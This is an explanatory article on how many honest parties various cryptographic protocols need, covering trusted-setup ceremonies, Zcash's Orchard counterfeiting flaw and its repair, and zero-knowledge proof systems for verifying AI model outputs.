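A ceremony needs fewer honest participants than most protocols in which several parties compute something together. Many of those protocols are secure only if more than half of the parties are honest, and some need more than two thirds. *Trust-efficient design*, a post on the research forum of the Ethereum rollup Arbitrum, treats every such requirement as a disadvantage that designers may accept if they get enough in return. Requiring only one honest party is a smaller disadvantage, but designers who do so can usually no longer guarantee that the protocol will finish.

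Cryptographers want four guarantees from a joint computation. Secrecy means nobody learns more than their own input and the result. Correctness means no honest party accepts a wrong result. Fairness means cheaters cannot get the result and withhold it from everyone else. Completion means the honest parties get the result no matter what the cheaters do.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in *How to Play any Mental Game* (1987) that an honest majority can have all four for any calculation. In *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (1988), Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed what is possible against cheats with unlimited computing power. Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or improved on this in 1989.

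| Who must be honest | What this guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| one named party | all four, if that party is honest | Linea's test string |
| everyone, though some may pool what they see | all four | Goldreich and colleagues' basic protocol |
| more than two thirds | all four, even against unlimited computing power | Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol |
| more than half | all four, with cryptography or a broadcast channel | Goldreich and colleagues' full protocol; Rabin and Ben-Or's |
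| at least one | secrecy and correctness | a version of Goldreich and colleagues' protocol that cheats can stop |

### Where a half and a third come from

These protocols rely on secret sharing, which splits a number so that a group of a chosen size can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing. Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve want to share the number 42 so that any three can recover it. Alice picks a random quadratic that equals 42 at zero, say 42 + 3X + 2X², and gives the five people its values at 1 to 5, which are 47, 56, 69, 86 and 6 modulo 101. Three values determine a quadratic, so Alice, Bob and Carol can calculate 3·47 − 3·56 + 69 = 42. Any two values are consistent with every possible secret. (Alice already knows the number here, but in a real protocol it would usually be an intermediate result that nobody has seen.)

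To add two shared numbers, people add their shares. Multiplying is harder, because the product of two quadratics has degree 4 and takes five values to determine. Five people have exactly enough, and Ben-Or and colleagues describe how they can then reduce the degree to 2. In general, if t people who pool their shares must learn nothing, the polynomials have degree t and a multiplication takes 2t + 1 people. So the protocol stays private only if fewer than half of the people pool their shares. This limit is strict unless the protocol relies on cryptography. For example, two people who each hold a bit cannot otherwise find out whether at least one of the bits is 1 without one of them leaking more than the answer.

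The limit drops to just under a third if people may also lie about their shares. Determining a polynomial of degree t takes t + 1 values, and locating and correcting t false values takes another 2t, so the group needs at least 3t + 1 people. A group of five can therefore tolerate one liar. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård reached the same limits independently in 1988. They used zero-knowledge proofs instead of error correction, which left a tiny chance of error.

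Even agreeing on a message is hard when a third of the parties may lie. Suppose Bob tells Alice "yes", but Carol reports that Bob told her "no". Alice knows that one of them is lying but not which. Graham notes in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* that no deterministic protocol can solve this problem when at least a third of the parties are faulty. Random choices help only a little. In one version with three parties and one liar, the best possible chance of agreement is about 62%.

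A broadcast channel removes this difficulty by ensuring that everyone hears the same message. Rabin and Ben-Or used one to raise the limit from a third to a half. In their protocol, the other parties hold check values for each share, so anyone who changes a share will almost certainly be caught. The honest parties can discard false shares instead of correcting them, and need only t + 1 genuine ones. Beaver reached the same limit in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors*, using a new kind of zero-knowledge proof that needs no unproven assumptions.

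Goldreich and his co-authors showed how to tolerate cheats who make up fewer than half the parties, assuming that the cheats have limited computing power. Each party proves in zero knowledge that every message follows the protocol, so a cheat must either behave correctly or be caught. If someone stops, the majority can reconstruct that person's input from the shares they hold and carry on. Without an honest majority, this recovery would be unsafe, because a dishonest group could use it to read people's inputs. Goldreich writes on his summary page, *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, that in that case dishonest players can suspend the calculation, although the others will detect them.

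### What a cheat gains by stopping

A party who stops a protocol early can bias its result. Suppose Alice and Bob want to toss a coin over the phone. Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces his, and Alice then reveals hers. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Alice knows the result before Bob does, so if she wants a 1 and sees a 0, she can hang up. If Bob then tosses his own coin to decide the result, she gets her 1 with probability 3/4.

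Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no protocol removes this advantage entirely. At every point in the conversation, each person has a fallback bit, which they would use if the other hung up then. Before they have exchanged any messages, the fallbacks are independent. By the end, both should equal the result of the toss. So at some point, one person's fallback must reflect something that the other's does not yet reflect. A cheat can follow the protocol up to that point, look at their own fallback, and stop if they dislike it.

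If the two always agree when both are honest and the protocol has r rounds, one of these strategies shifts the odds by at least 1/(8r + 2). That is about 0.12 percentage points for 100 rounds. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the cheating party only has to run the honest program and choose when to quit. Cleve also describes a protocol in which the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so making the bias ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

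For larger groups, Cleve divides the parties into two halves and treats each half as one person, so the result doesn't show that a single member of a large group can bias a toss. Beimel, Omri and Orlov state the result for cases where at least half of the parties are malicious in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*.

### Secrecy against completion among five people

Suppose the five people sharing the number 42 decide that even four of them should not be able to recover it. They can use five random numbers that add up to 42 modulo 101, such as 10, 30, 5, 60 and 38. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave can add their shares to get 4 modulo 101, but without Eve's share the secret could still be any number from 0 to 100.

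Eve cannot read the secret alone either, but she can stop the others from recovering it. If the others announce their shares first, she can add her 38, learn that the secret is 42, and say nothing. The protocol has kept the secret from every group of four, but it does not guarantee fairness or that it will finish.

The table shows what happens for each number of shares that the group could require.

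| Shares needed | Smallest group that can read the secret | Smallest group that can block its recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns add up to six, one more than the number of people. If the group wants to recover the secret even when four people are missing, the fifth must be able to do it alone, and could then do it without the others' permission. If the group wants to stop four colluders from recovering the secret, all five people must be needed, so any one of them can block the rest. This tradeoff follows from who has the information, so better cryptography doesn't change it.

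### Why a ceremony can continue without Eve

If Eve refuses to take part in a ceremony, the other four can multiply their secrets together without hers. This gives a different τ, but nobody needed a particular one. In the previous example, Eve's 38 was part of the answer, so the others could not leave it out.

Wang and colleagues explain that the general impossibility results don't apply to ceremonies for this reason and because it is easy to see who caused a failure. Participants take turns, so everyone knows whose contribution is missing, and the public checks reveal any malformed contribution. The coordinator can set a time limit, skip anyone who misses it, and exclude them from future attempts. A dishonest participant who stays to the end can still bias τ slightly, but this doesn't help a forger. Fairness isn't a concern either, because the result is a public string that everyone receives.

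Correctness doesn't require any honest participants, since anyone can check the string. The honest participant is needed only for secrecy.

However, a ceremony that skips people can lose its secrecy. Suppose Carol is the only honest one of the five and her internet connection fails. If the coordinator skips her, the ceremony will finish on time, and the other four will be able to work out τ. In Zcash's first ceremony, the protocol would have stopped instead. An attacker may therefore find it easier to disconnect Carol than to corrupt her, and anyone relying on the string needs to check which of the invited participants contributed. A ceremony that stays open for months reduces this risk because Carol can try again later.

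### Parties who must stay honest

In his 2020 essay "Trust Models", reprinted in *Proof of Stake* (2022), Vitalik Buterin classifies systems by how many people have to behave as expected, and out of how many. He puts ceremonies in the "1 of N" category, which he says is arguably much closer to needing no trust than to needing an honest majority.

Simple arithmetic supports Buterin. Suppose each party has a 60% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. With five parties, there is a 7.8% chance that all are dishonest and a 68% chance that most are. With 101 parties, the chance that all are dishonest falls to about 4 in 10²³, while the chance that most are rises to 98%. Buterin's claim that an honest-majority system becomes more valuable as it grows is therefore true only if each party is more likely to be honest than not. A system that needs only one honest party benefits from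 more members even when each is probably dishonest, as long as the new members don't fail for the same reasons as the old ones.

But systems in this category differ in how long the one party has to stay honest. A ceremony participant may need to behave well for only three minutes and can then disappear, while other systems require much more of the honest party.

Mix networks, which David Chaum described in 1981, hide who sent which message. With three servers, each sender wraps a message in three layers of encryption. Each server removes one layer from every message in a batch, shuffles the batch and passes it on. If one server keeps its shuffle secret, the other two cannot match the messages that came out to those that went in. When Bryan Ford and his colleagues designed Dissent, an anonymous messaging system, they called the assumption that at least one server is honest "anytrust".

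An anytrust mix network needs at least one honest server for every batch, though it doesn't have to be the same one each time. In the basic design, every server must also be online, so one server's failure stops delivery. Skipping a server is harder than skipping a ceremony participant, because the senders have already encrypted their messages to it.

Arbitrum uses the name AnyTrust for a system that needs two honest parties. A committee promises to store a blockchain's data, and the chain accepts the promise when all but one of the members have signed. If at least two members are honest, at least one of them must have signed, and that member will supply the data to anyone who asks. If too few members sign, the chain publishes its data on Ethereum instead. This costs more, but it prevents a few uncooperative members from halting the chain.

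Buterin also puts fraud proofs in the "1 of N" category. In an optimistic rollup, which uses them, an operator publishes results without proving them, and Ethereum accepts each result unless someone proves it wrong within a set time, often about a week. One honest watcher is enough to stop a false result, but that watcher has to be online, have the data, repeat the calculation, notice the error and get the proof onto Ethereum before the deadline. Lite-PoT needs both an honest contributor, who deletes a secret once, and an honest watcher, who challenges malformed strings throughout the ceremony.

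Suppose each of five watchers has an independent 10% chance of missing any given false result. All five would miss it one time in 100,000. Five ceremony participants who each had an independent 10% chance of failing would give the same risk, but a ceremony takes that risk only once. A rollup that publishes a result every hour does so 8,760 times a year, so the chance that at least one result in a year goes unchecked is about 8.4%. An attacker who doesn't know which result will go unchecked gains little, especially if the operator loses a deposit for each false result that someone catches. An attacker who can see when the watchers are all offline, or can knock them offline, can publish a false result then.

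Watchers may also lose interest. Buterin describes searching for fraud as slightly altruistic by default, and HackerNoon's copy of his essay, *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, refers to the "verifier's dilemma". Checking costs money, and if cheating is rare it hardly ever earns a reward, so each watcher is tempted to leave it to the others. If checking costs $10 a day and catching a fraud pays $10,000, a watcher must expect to catch more than one fraud every thousand days to make a profit. As watchers deter more fraud, they have less reason to keep checking. Buterin says designers can change the rewards to make checking profitable.

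One important advantage of continuing systems is that people can repair them. A rollup's users can replace a watcher who has gone offline, and if a false result gets through, anyone with the data can see it afterward. Nobody can add a better participant to a ceremony after it closes, and a leaked τ may never be discovered. Buterin writes that in a "1 of N" system, if the party you are dealing with disappears or turns evil, "you can just switch to another one". This works for watchers, but a ceremony's users don't deal with any one participant, and they have nobody to switch to if all the participants were dishonest.

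### Keys that people still need

Ideally, every participant in a ceremony deletes their secret, but if every member of a group that holds its money under a shared key did the same, the group would lose access to the money.

With a threshold signature, a chosen number of people can sign a transaction together without putting the whole key in one place. They create the key through distributed key generation. Each of the five people picks a random number, splits it with a polynomial as in the example of the number 42, and gives everyone a share. Each person then adds up the shares they received. The key is the sum of the five random numbers, but nobody has calculated that sum.

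As in a ceremony, one honest person's random number makes the result unpredictable. But that person has given out shares of it, so if any three of the five people can sign, any three can also steal the key, and one honest person is not enough. If the group required all five to sign, one honest person would be enough to keep the key secret, but losing one share would lock the group out of its money.

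Suppose a key is split into five shares, and each share has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year and a separate 5% chance of being lost. If any three shares can recover the key, the chance that a thief gets enough of them is about 0.12%, and so is the chance that the owners lose too many. If all five are needed, the risk of theft falls to one in 3.2 million, but the risk of losing the key rises to about 23%. A ceremony can make all n secrets necessary to recover τ because no honest participant needs to recover it, so losing a secret does no harm.

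The people who hold a shared key also remain targets for as long as they use it, and a thief can collect their shares one at a time over several years. To prevent this, the group can regularly replace its shares with new ones for the same key, which don't combine with the old ones. But this works only if enough members delete their old shares, and like ceremony participants, they can't prove that they did.

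The internet's domain-name system also has a key that must stay usable. Wang and colleagues leave its ceremonies out of their survey because these are signing ceremonies, which people must repeat periodically. One kind of system can also depend on the other. Wang and colleagues point out that powers-of-tau strings make some threshold signatures possible without resource-intensive key generation. A group using such a scheme relies on one honest participant in a past ceremony and on enough of its own members staying honest.

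### One system with several trust assumptions

Zcash's first ceremony belongs in two of Buterin's categories. It needed one honest participant out of six to keep τ secret, but all six had to cooperate for it to finish. He calls the category in which everyone must behave "dystopian", which is too harsh here because a failed run would have wasted only time. Buterin allows for this by also considering how badly a system fails when its assumption is wrong. He distinguishes a liveness failure, when people temporarily can't do something, from a safety failure, when something happens that the system should have prevented.

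Buterin writes that the safety of optimistic rollups depends on an honest majority of the underlying blockchain's participants, although he classifies fraud proofs in general differently. The honest-majority label is more accurate for rollups because a watcher can prove fraud only if the blockchain accepts the proof. If most of the parties who run the chain ignore the watcher until the deadline passes, the false result stands.

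His entry for rollups that use zero-knowledge proofs is less accurate, since it lists "no safety-failure risks". Many of these rollups use Groth's system or KZG commitments, so their safety depends on one honest participant in a ceremony, who may have left years before the rollup's first transaction. If no participant was honest, Ethereum could accept a false result without giving anyone time to object.

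## Does removing the setup remove the trust?

On 31 May 2022, Zcash opened a private pool called Orchard. Its proofs need no ceremony, so its users don't have to trust that anyone deleted a secret. But until June 2026, anyone who understood the pool's code well enough could have made counterfeit coins in it without leaving a trace.

### Points that nobody chose

Orchard uses a proof system called Halo 2. Like KZG, it commits to a polynomial by publishing one curve point, but it uses a list of unrelated points called generators instead of the powers of a secret number. A program makes the generators by hashing a public phrase with a counter attached and turning each hash into a point, and anyone can repeat this. Nobody knows how many times you would have to add one generator to itself to reach another. Finding out would mean computing a discrete logarithm (recovering x from [x]), the same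 hard problem that protects τ.

With four generators, the commitment to X² + 3 is 3·G₀ + 0·G₁ + 1·G₂ + 0·G₃. Anyone who found a different polynomial with the same commitment would also have found a relation between the generators, and cryptographers believe that finding one is infeasible.

Without τ, the verifier can't check an opening with the pairing equation. Halo 2 uses an inner-product argument instead. Suppose the prover claims that X² + 3 equals 7 at 2. This means that if you multiply the coefficients (3, 0, 1, 0) by the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8), entry by entry, the results add up to 7. Such a sum is an inner product. The prover could send all the coefficients, but it is shorter to halve both lists repeatedly:

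1. The prover multiplies the halves crosswise and sends the results. (3, 0) with (4, 8) gives 12, and (1, 0) with (1, 2) gives 1.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 2.
3. The prover adds 2 times the second half of the coefficients to the first half and gets (5, 0). The verifier adds 1/2 times the second half of the powers to the first half and gets (3, 6).
4. The inner product of the new lists should be 7 + 12/2 + 1·2 = 15, and 5·3 + 0·6 is indeed 15.

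After another round, each list has one number left, and the prover reveals the one from their list. The list of generators shrinks in the same way as the list of powers, which ties the prover to the coefficients in the commitment. In practice, curve points encode the crosswise results, and a hash function supplies the challenges.

A prover who claims 9 instead of 7 could send 8 and 1 in the first step, since 9 + 8/2 + 1·2 is also 15. But this works only if the challenge is 2, and the prover has to send the numbers before seeing the challenge. Any false pair works for at most two of the roughly 2²⁵⁴ possible challenges.

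### Longer proofs and slower checks

The verifier must also shrink the list of generators, which takes about one curve multiplication per generator. The table compares the two ways of opening a commitment. It uses 32-byte points for Halo 2's curves and leaves out the one or two numbers at the end of the argument.

| | KZG | Inner-product argument |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, 2,048 coefficients | 48 bytes | 22 points, 704 bytes |
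| Opening, 2²⁸ coefficients | 48 bytes | 56 points, 1,792 bytes |
| Verifier's main work | 2 pairings | one multiplication per coefficient |

Orchard's polynomials have 2,048 coefficients. A complete proof also contains many commitments and values, so it is much longer than one opening. In Orchard, a payment that spends two coins and creates two needs a 7,264-byte proof. In Sapling, the older pool that uses Groth's system, the same payment needs four 192-byte proofs, or 768 bytes in all.

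For large circuits, the verifier's work is the bigger problem. Halo, which Sean Bowe, Jack Grigg and Daira Hopwood published in 2019, lets verifiers postpone this work. In the example with four generators, two rounds with the challenges u and v leave the single point G₀ + G₁/v + G₂/u + G₃/(uv). This point is a commitment to a polynomial whose coefficients depend only on the challenges. A verifier can therefore multiply the claims about many such points by random numbers, add them up and check only the total. This technique, called accumulation, allows a chain in which each proof confirms the one before, with one slow check at the end. Orchard payments don't form such chains, but computers on the Zcash network use a similar shortcut to check many payments together.

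The other main kind of transparent system uses only hash functions. The prover puts a polynomial's values into a Merkle tree, reveals the values at random positions, and shows that they fit a polynomial of low enough degree. STARKs work this way. Their proofs usually take tens or hundreds of kilobytes, so projects often compress them with Groth's system.

### The pools that still depend on a ceremony

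Electric Coin Company combined Halo's commitments with Plonk's way of describing circuits to make Halo 2. When Orchard opened, coins in the older pools stayed there until their owners moved them. At the end of 2026, Zcash still has pools both with and without a trusted setup.

| Pool | Opened | Proof system | Depends on a ceremony | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprout | 2016 | BCTV14, then Groth's from 2018 | yes | closed to deposits since 2020 |
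| Sapling | 2018 | Groth's | yes | open |
| Orchard | 2022 | Halo 2 | no | withdrawals only since July 2026 |
| Ironwood | 2026 | Halo 2 | no | open |

The network stopped accepting proofs made with the six participants' 2016 parameters when Sprout changed systems. Sapling still uses the parameters from the 2018 ceremony, and until it is empty, its users rely on at least one honest participant in each phase of that ceremony. In late November 2026, Sapling held about 400,000 ZEC (Zcash's coin), worth around $300 million, according to CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026). Zakura, a development team led by Bowe and Dev Ojha, wants to close Sapling to deposits, but the proposal has no date and has not been approved.

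### The missing equation

In April 2026, Shielded Labs, a Zcash development group, hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby to look for flaws. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes what he found. Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby used it shortly afterward to examine the Orchard circuit, and on 29 May he discovered a way to forge coins. With the model's help, he wrote a complete exploit that produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

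The flaw was in the part of the circuit that multiplies a curve point, called the base, by a number. The middle stage of this multiplication uses its own copies of the base. The circuit's equations forced these copies to equal one another but didn't force them to equal the real base.

Suppose the base hides 4 and the number is 13. The middle stage handles 10 of the 13, leaving 3, so the correct result is 3·4 + 10·4 = 52. A cheat who wants 72 replaces the 4 in the middle stage with 6 and gets 3·4 + 10·6 = 72. In the real circuit the 4 and the 72 are hidden inside points, but the cheat can calculate the false point because they know the 3 and the 10.

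Orchard used this multiplication to check that the payer's keys belong to the coin. Spending a coin reveals a serial number derived from one of those keys, so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software flaws, describes how an attacker can get around this by making up a false key, which gives the coin a new serial number, and then choosing the false point that makes the key pass the check. Repeating this with other keys lets the attacker spend one coin many times, and the serial numbers look just like those from honest payments.

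The flaw also allowed theft, because someone who knew the private details of another person's coin could spend it with their own key. For example, an attacker who broke into the software wallet that showed a user's balance could have taken the coins even if the spending key was on a separate hardware device. The developers' announcement in June mentioned only double-spending, and the advisory added theft a month later.

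The developers repaired the circuit by adding a constraint that makes the first copy equal the real base. The existing equations then force the other copies to match. Ordinary tests could not have revealed the gap, because an honest wallet always fills in the right point. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) describes this as a general danger for anyone who builds circuits with Halo 2's components.

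Orchard had no τ, but a flaw in it still made forgery possible. Without a setup, users don't have to rely on strangers to have deleted their secrets. They still rely on the circuit to contain every necessary equation, on the software to enforce it, and on the mathematics behind the proofs, as do users of ceremony-based systems. The 2019 bug in Tornado Cash was also a missing equation, in a system that had a ceremony. Halo 2 removed one source of risk, and the Orchard flaw is not evidence that transparent systems are less safe.

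### Two emergency upgrades

Hornby reported the flaw late on 29 May to Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers maintain much of the protocol. They confirmed it within hours. According to their account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the new code would have shown attackers where to find the flaw, so before fixing the circuit, the developers arranged for the network to reject all Orchard payments.

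The first attempt to activate this block failed because of coordination problems. A second patch succeeded about two hours later than planned, and the corrected circuit followed roughly 24 hours after that. The published dates differ because of time zones.

| Step | Block | US Mountain time | UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network stops accepting Orchard payments | 3,363,426 | 1 June, about 21:30 | 2 June, about 03:30 |
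| Orchard reopens with the corrected circuit | 3,364,600 | 2 June, 22:05 | 3 June, 04:05 |

Shielded Labs dates these steps to 1 and 2 June, while The Defiant reports that the Zcash Foundation dates them to 2 and 3 June.

The groups also describe the risk of past counterfeiting differently. ZODL and the Foundation say there is no evidence of exploitation and the total supply is intact. Shielded Labs considers exploitation unlikely but says cryptography alone can't settle the question. These statements are compatible, since a turnstile reveals forgery only if a pool runs out of coins. The pool held about 4.5 million ZEC, or 27% of the supply, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* (2026). Even a large forgery might therefore not have shown up. Payment patterns might offer clues, but OSV calls such analysis inconclusive.

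Shielded Labs gives three reasons to think nobody exploited the flaw. Many expert cryptographers had missed it, Hornby was unusually skilled and had the newest AI tools, and the developers fixed it within days of his discovery. The first two are reasonable grounds for doubting that someone else found it earlier. The third has no bearing on the four years before he found it. Wilcox and colleagues advise users not to rely on their assessment, or on anyone else's.

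The turnstile is also software and can have faults. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (2026) lists a bug in the turnstile's accounting among the flaws that Shielded Labs reported to the Foundation in April.

### Ironwood and the older coins

Ironwood, the pool that replaces Orchard, has been live since 28 July 2026. It uses the corrected Orchard circuit with minor changes and still runs on Halo 2, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). On the same day, Orchard stopped accepting deposits and internal payments, allowing only withdrawals. It held about 3.66 million ZEC at the time. CoinGape reports that Ironwood held about 85% of all coins in private pools by late November.

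ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* says that genuine coins will cross into Ironwood while any counterfeits will be stranded. But as with Sprout, the turnstile can't distinguish forged coins from genuine ones. Galaxy Research, part of an investment company that may hold ZEC, correctly notes that whoever leaves last would bear any shortfall. This gives people a reason to move early, although the first to arrive in a new pool have less privacy because fewer people are using it.

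If Orchard empties without a shortfall, that won't prove that nobody used the flaw, though Galaxy also claims it will. Lost keys can hide a shortfall, as they could have in Sprout. Theft wouldn't show up either, because it changes who owns the coins but not how many there are.

### What the Lean proof covers

Project Tachyon, another Zcash development effort, set out to prove that Ironwood has no undetectable counterfeiting flaw. It used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its developers said AI had cut such work from years to weeks, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). The proof that accompanied Ironwood in July contains more than 2,700 theorems, but that number matters less than what the final theorem establishes and whether the model it describes matches the deployed circuit.

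The project concentrated on the protocol's specification because only a flaw there can allow undetectable counterfeiting, according to CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs*. The article says people can catch an ordinary software bug later by replaying the blockchain's history. During the replay, a corrected program will reject any rule-breaking payment that the faulty program accepted.

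This argument works only if the specification includes the equations in the deployed circuit. The Orchard flaw was in the code that produced those equations, while the written rules required the right check. Replaying the history could not have exposed a forger, because old proofs pass under the old circuit whether or not they were forged. The corrected circuit needs a different verification key, so it would reject all old proofs, forged or not.

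A proof about a circuit also has to describe the right circuit. In June, two consultants from zkSecurity spent a week auditing Orchard for the Tachyon Foundation. They produced a Lean proof that the whole circuit enforces its rules and accepts honest payments. The proof assumes one unproven mathematical statement about the number of points on one of Halo 2's curves, an assumption they consider harmless. But they had translated the circuit into Lean by hand, with help from AI, and nothing guaranteed that the translation matched the original code.

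In one of zkSecurity's findings, the translation hid a flaw. The original hash function accepted an empty message and then let the prover flip the sign of the result. The language models' version required at least one piece of input, which made the theorem provable but left the flaw out of the model. Orchard never hashes empty messages, so its users were not at risk. zkSecurity still thinks its process would very probably have exposed any flaw in the complete circuit, and it was working on a mechanical link to the original code when it published the audit.

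An earlier project also shows that checked theorems don't guarantee a safe circuit. oxarbitrage's *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* describes six collections of Lean proofs, from the underlying curves up to Halo 2's components. Lean had checked every theorem that oxarbitrage claimed. The work was online by early May 2026, but it did not reveal the flaw before Hornby found it.

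Bowe claimed on X that the July proof had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from Ironwood. ZODL says the proof rules out design errors under certain cryptographic assumptions but doesn't cover every line of code. Independent audits are supposed to cover the rest. ZODL's description is the better guide for users, because Halo 2 is secure only if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, and nobody has proved that they are.

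### What a quantum computer would change

The owner of a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate τ from a public string, even if every participant had been honest. They would need the quantum computer only once, and could then forge proofs on an ordinary laptop for as long as verifiers used the string.

In March 2026, researchers at Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could find a discrete logarithm on Bitcoin's 256-bit curve within minutes. Existing machines have far fewer qubits. BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's ceremony and Sapling use, has 381-bit coordinates, so attacking it would take somewhat more of them.

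Halo 2 would fail as well. Suppose an attacker uses a quantum computer to discover that G₁ is 6·G₀. The commitment to 5X + 3 is 3·G₀ + 5·G₁, or 33·G₀. The commitment to 4X + 9 is 9·G₀ + 4·G₁, which is also 33·G₀. At X = 2, the first polynomial equals 13 and the second equals 17, so the attacker can open the same commitment to either value. Knowing one discrete logarithm between two fixed generators would therefore give the attacker a reusable trapdoor, much like τ. The developers could hash a new phrase to get new generators without holding a ceremony, but the attacker could run the quantum computer again.

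CoinGape is therefore wrong to suggest that moving from Sapling to Ironwood protects coins from quantum computers. The move does protect them from advances that affect only pairings. A pairing turns curve points into elements of another group, where an attacker can search for τ with methods related to those for factoring large numbers. Halo 2's curves don't have a pairing that would help such an attacker. Zakura cited unconfirmed rumours that AI labs had made breakthroughs in factoring, though it called a practical attack on pairings highly speculative.

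Someone who learns τ in the future can't use it to change payments that the network has already accepted. A blockchain is safe from this attack if it stops accepting the old proofs before anyone can build the machine. Ironwood's developers have prepared for this by storing coins in a form that The Block calls quantum-recoverable, which is meant to let owners reclaim their coins by another method if the network has to abandon its present cryptography.

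Ethereum's researchers plan to replace KZG commitments with hash-based ones, and Buterin included this in a plan he published in February 2026. The main difficulty is that a hash-based proof of a blob's correct encoding could be about as large as the blob itself, which contains 131 kilobytes of data.

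## Where do AI agents depend on a trusted setup?

The kind of proof that hides Zcash payments can also show that a particular AI model produced a particular answer. This could be useful to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone, when they buy work from each other. Suppose agent A pays agent B for answers from an expensive model. B could save money by running a cheaper one, and A may not be able to tell from the answers. A could rerun the model itself, but then it wouldn't need B, and the owner may want to keep the model's weights secret. (Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training.)

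With a zero-knowledge proof, an AI agent can check a model's answer without rerunning the model or seeing its weights. But several systems that make these proofs use KZG commitments, and in those systems anyone who knows τ, the secret from the trusted setup, can pass off a false answer as the model's.

### From weights to a proof

Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, describe a system that handles many kinds of model. It works in five steps:

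1. The prover turns the model's fractions into whole numbers, because proof systems can't use fractions directly. With a scale of 1,024, 0.5 becomes 512 and 0.25 becomes 256. Their product is 131,072, and dividing by 1,024 gives 128, which stands for 0.125.
2. The prover encodes the weights as polynomials and publishes KZG commitments to them.
3. The prover runs the model on the question and commits to the results of each layer.
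4. The prover shows that each layer followed the rules. Many systems write all the rules as one large circuit, but ZKTorch builds them from 20 kinds of block, such as addition and matrix multiplication, each with its own proof method. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that the input and output appear together in a public table.
5. The prover merges proofs of the same kind, using an accumulation technique similar in purpose to Halo's. A model can have up to 100,000 blocks, so sending every proof separately would take too much space.

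Each block's committed output is the next block's input, so the prover can't swap in different values between layers. Lagrange, the company that makes a rival system called DeepProve, says a verifier needs only the question, the answer, the model's commitment and the verification keys.

### Which systems have a trapdoor?

EZKL, a tool for proving ordinary machine-learning models, needs a powers-of-tau string. Its *Setup* guide tells developers to download a file called kzg.srs but doesn't name the ceremony that produced it.

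Chen and his co-authors assume that ZKTorch's string comes from a ceremony with at least one honest participant, but the instructions in the system's code repository, uiuc-kang-lab's *ZKTorch*, suggest a weaker guarantee. The included string is too short for most models, so the instructions direct users to start a new ceremony with snarkjs. A user who does this alone makes every contribution and could keep the secret τ.

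DeepProve's public description doesn't name its commitment scheme. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) built a prototype on DeepProve's code and report that it uses HyperKZG, a version of KZG for polynomials with many variables. They generated their reference string with a test routine and warn that whoever runs this routine may know the trapdoor.

Other systems need no trusted setup. *NanoZK* (2026) uses Halo 2's inner-product argument, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) uses hashes. *FlashProve-Next* has a stage called "setup", but that stage only commits to the model and proves that the commitment is well formed, so it creates no secret τ.

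| System | Commitment scheme | Trusted setup | Source of the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL | KZG | yes | downloaded, ceremony not named in the guide |
| ZKTorch | KZG | yes | made by the user for most models |
| DeepProve | HyperKZG | yes | made locally in Lim and Yong's tests |
| NanoZK | inner-product argument | no | public generators |
| FlashProve-Next | hashes | no | none needed |

The next table gives one measurement for each. The EZKL figure comes from Chen and colleagues, who were presenting a competing system, and the DeepProve figure comes from Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* repository.

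| System | What it proved | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL | nanoGPT, 1 million weights | 16 minutes | not given |
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion weights, one token of input | 44 minutes | 22.9 MB |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 117 million weights, 512 tokens | 7.6 minutes | 10.7 MiB |
| NanoZK | one feed-forward part of a small model | 6.3 seconds | 3.2–3.7 KB |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 596 million weights, one reply | 65 minutes | 149.8 MB |

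These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the machines and tasks were different. The number of weights isn't a good guide to proving time either. ZKTorch took 6.6 days to prove one run of 3D-UNet, an image model with only 19 million weights, probably because its input was a three-dimensional image with about two million points. Results for the same system also vary. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute for GPT-2, while the repository gives 67.

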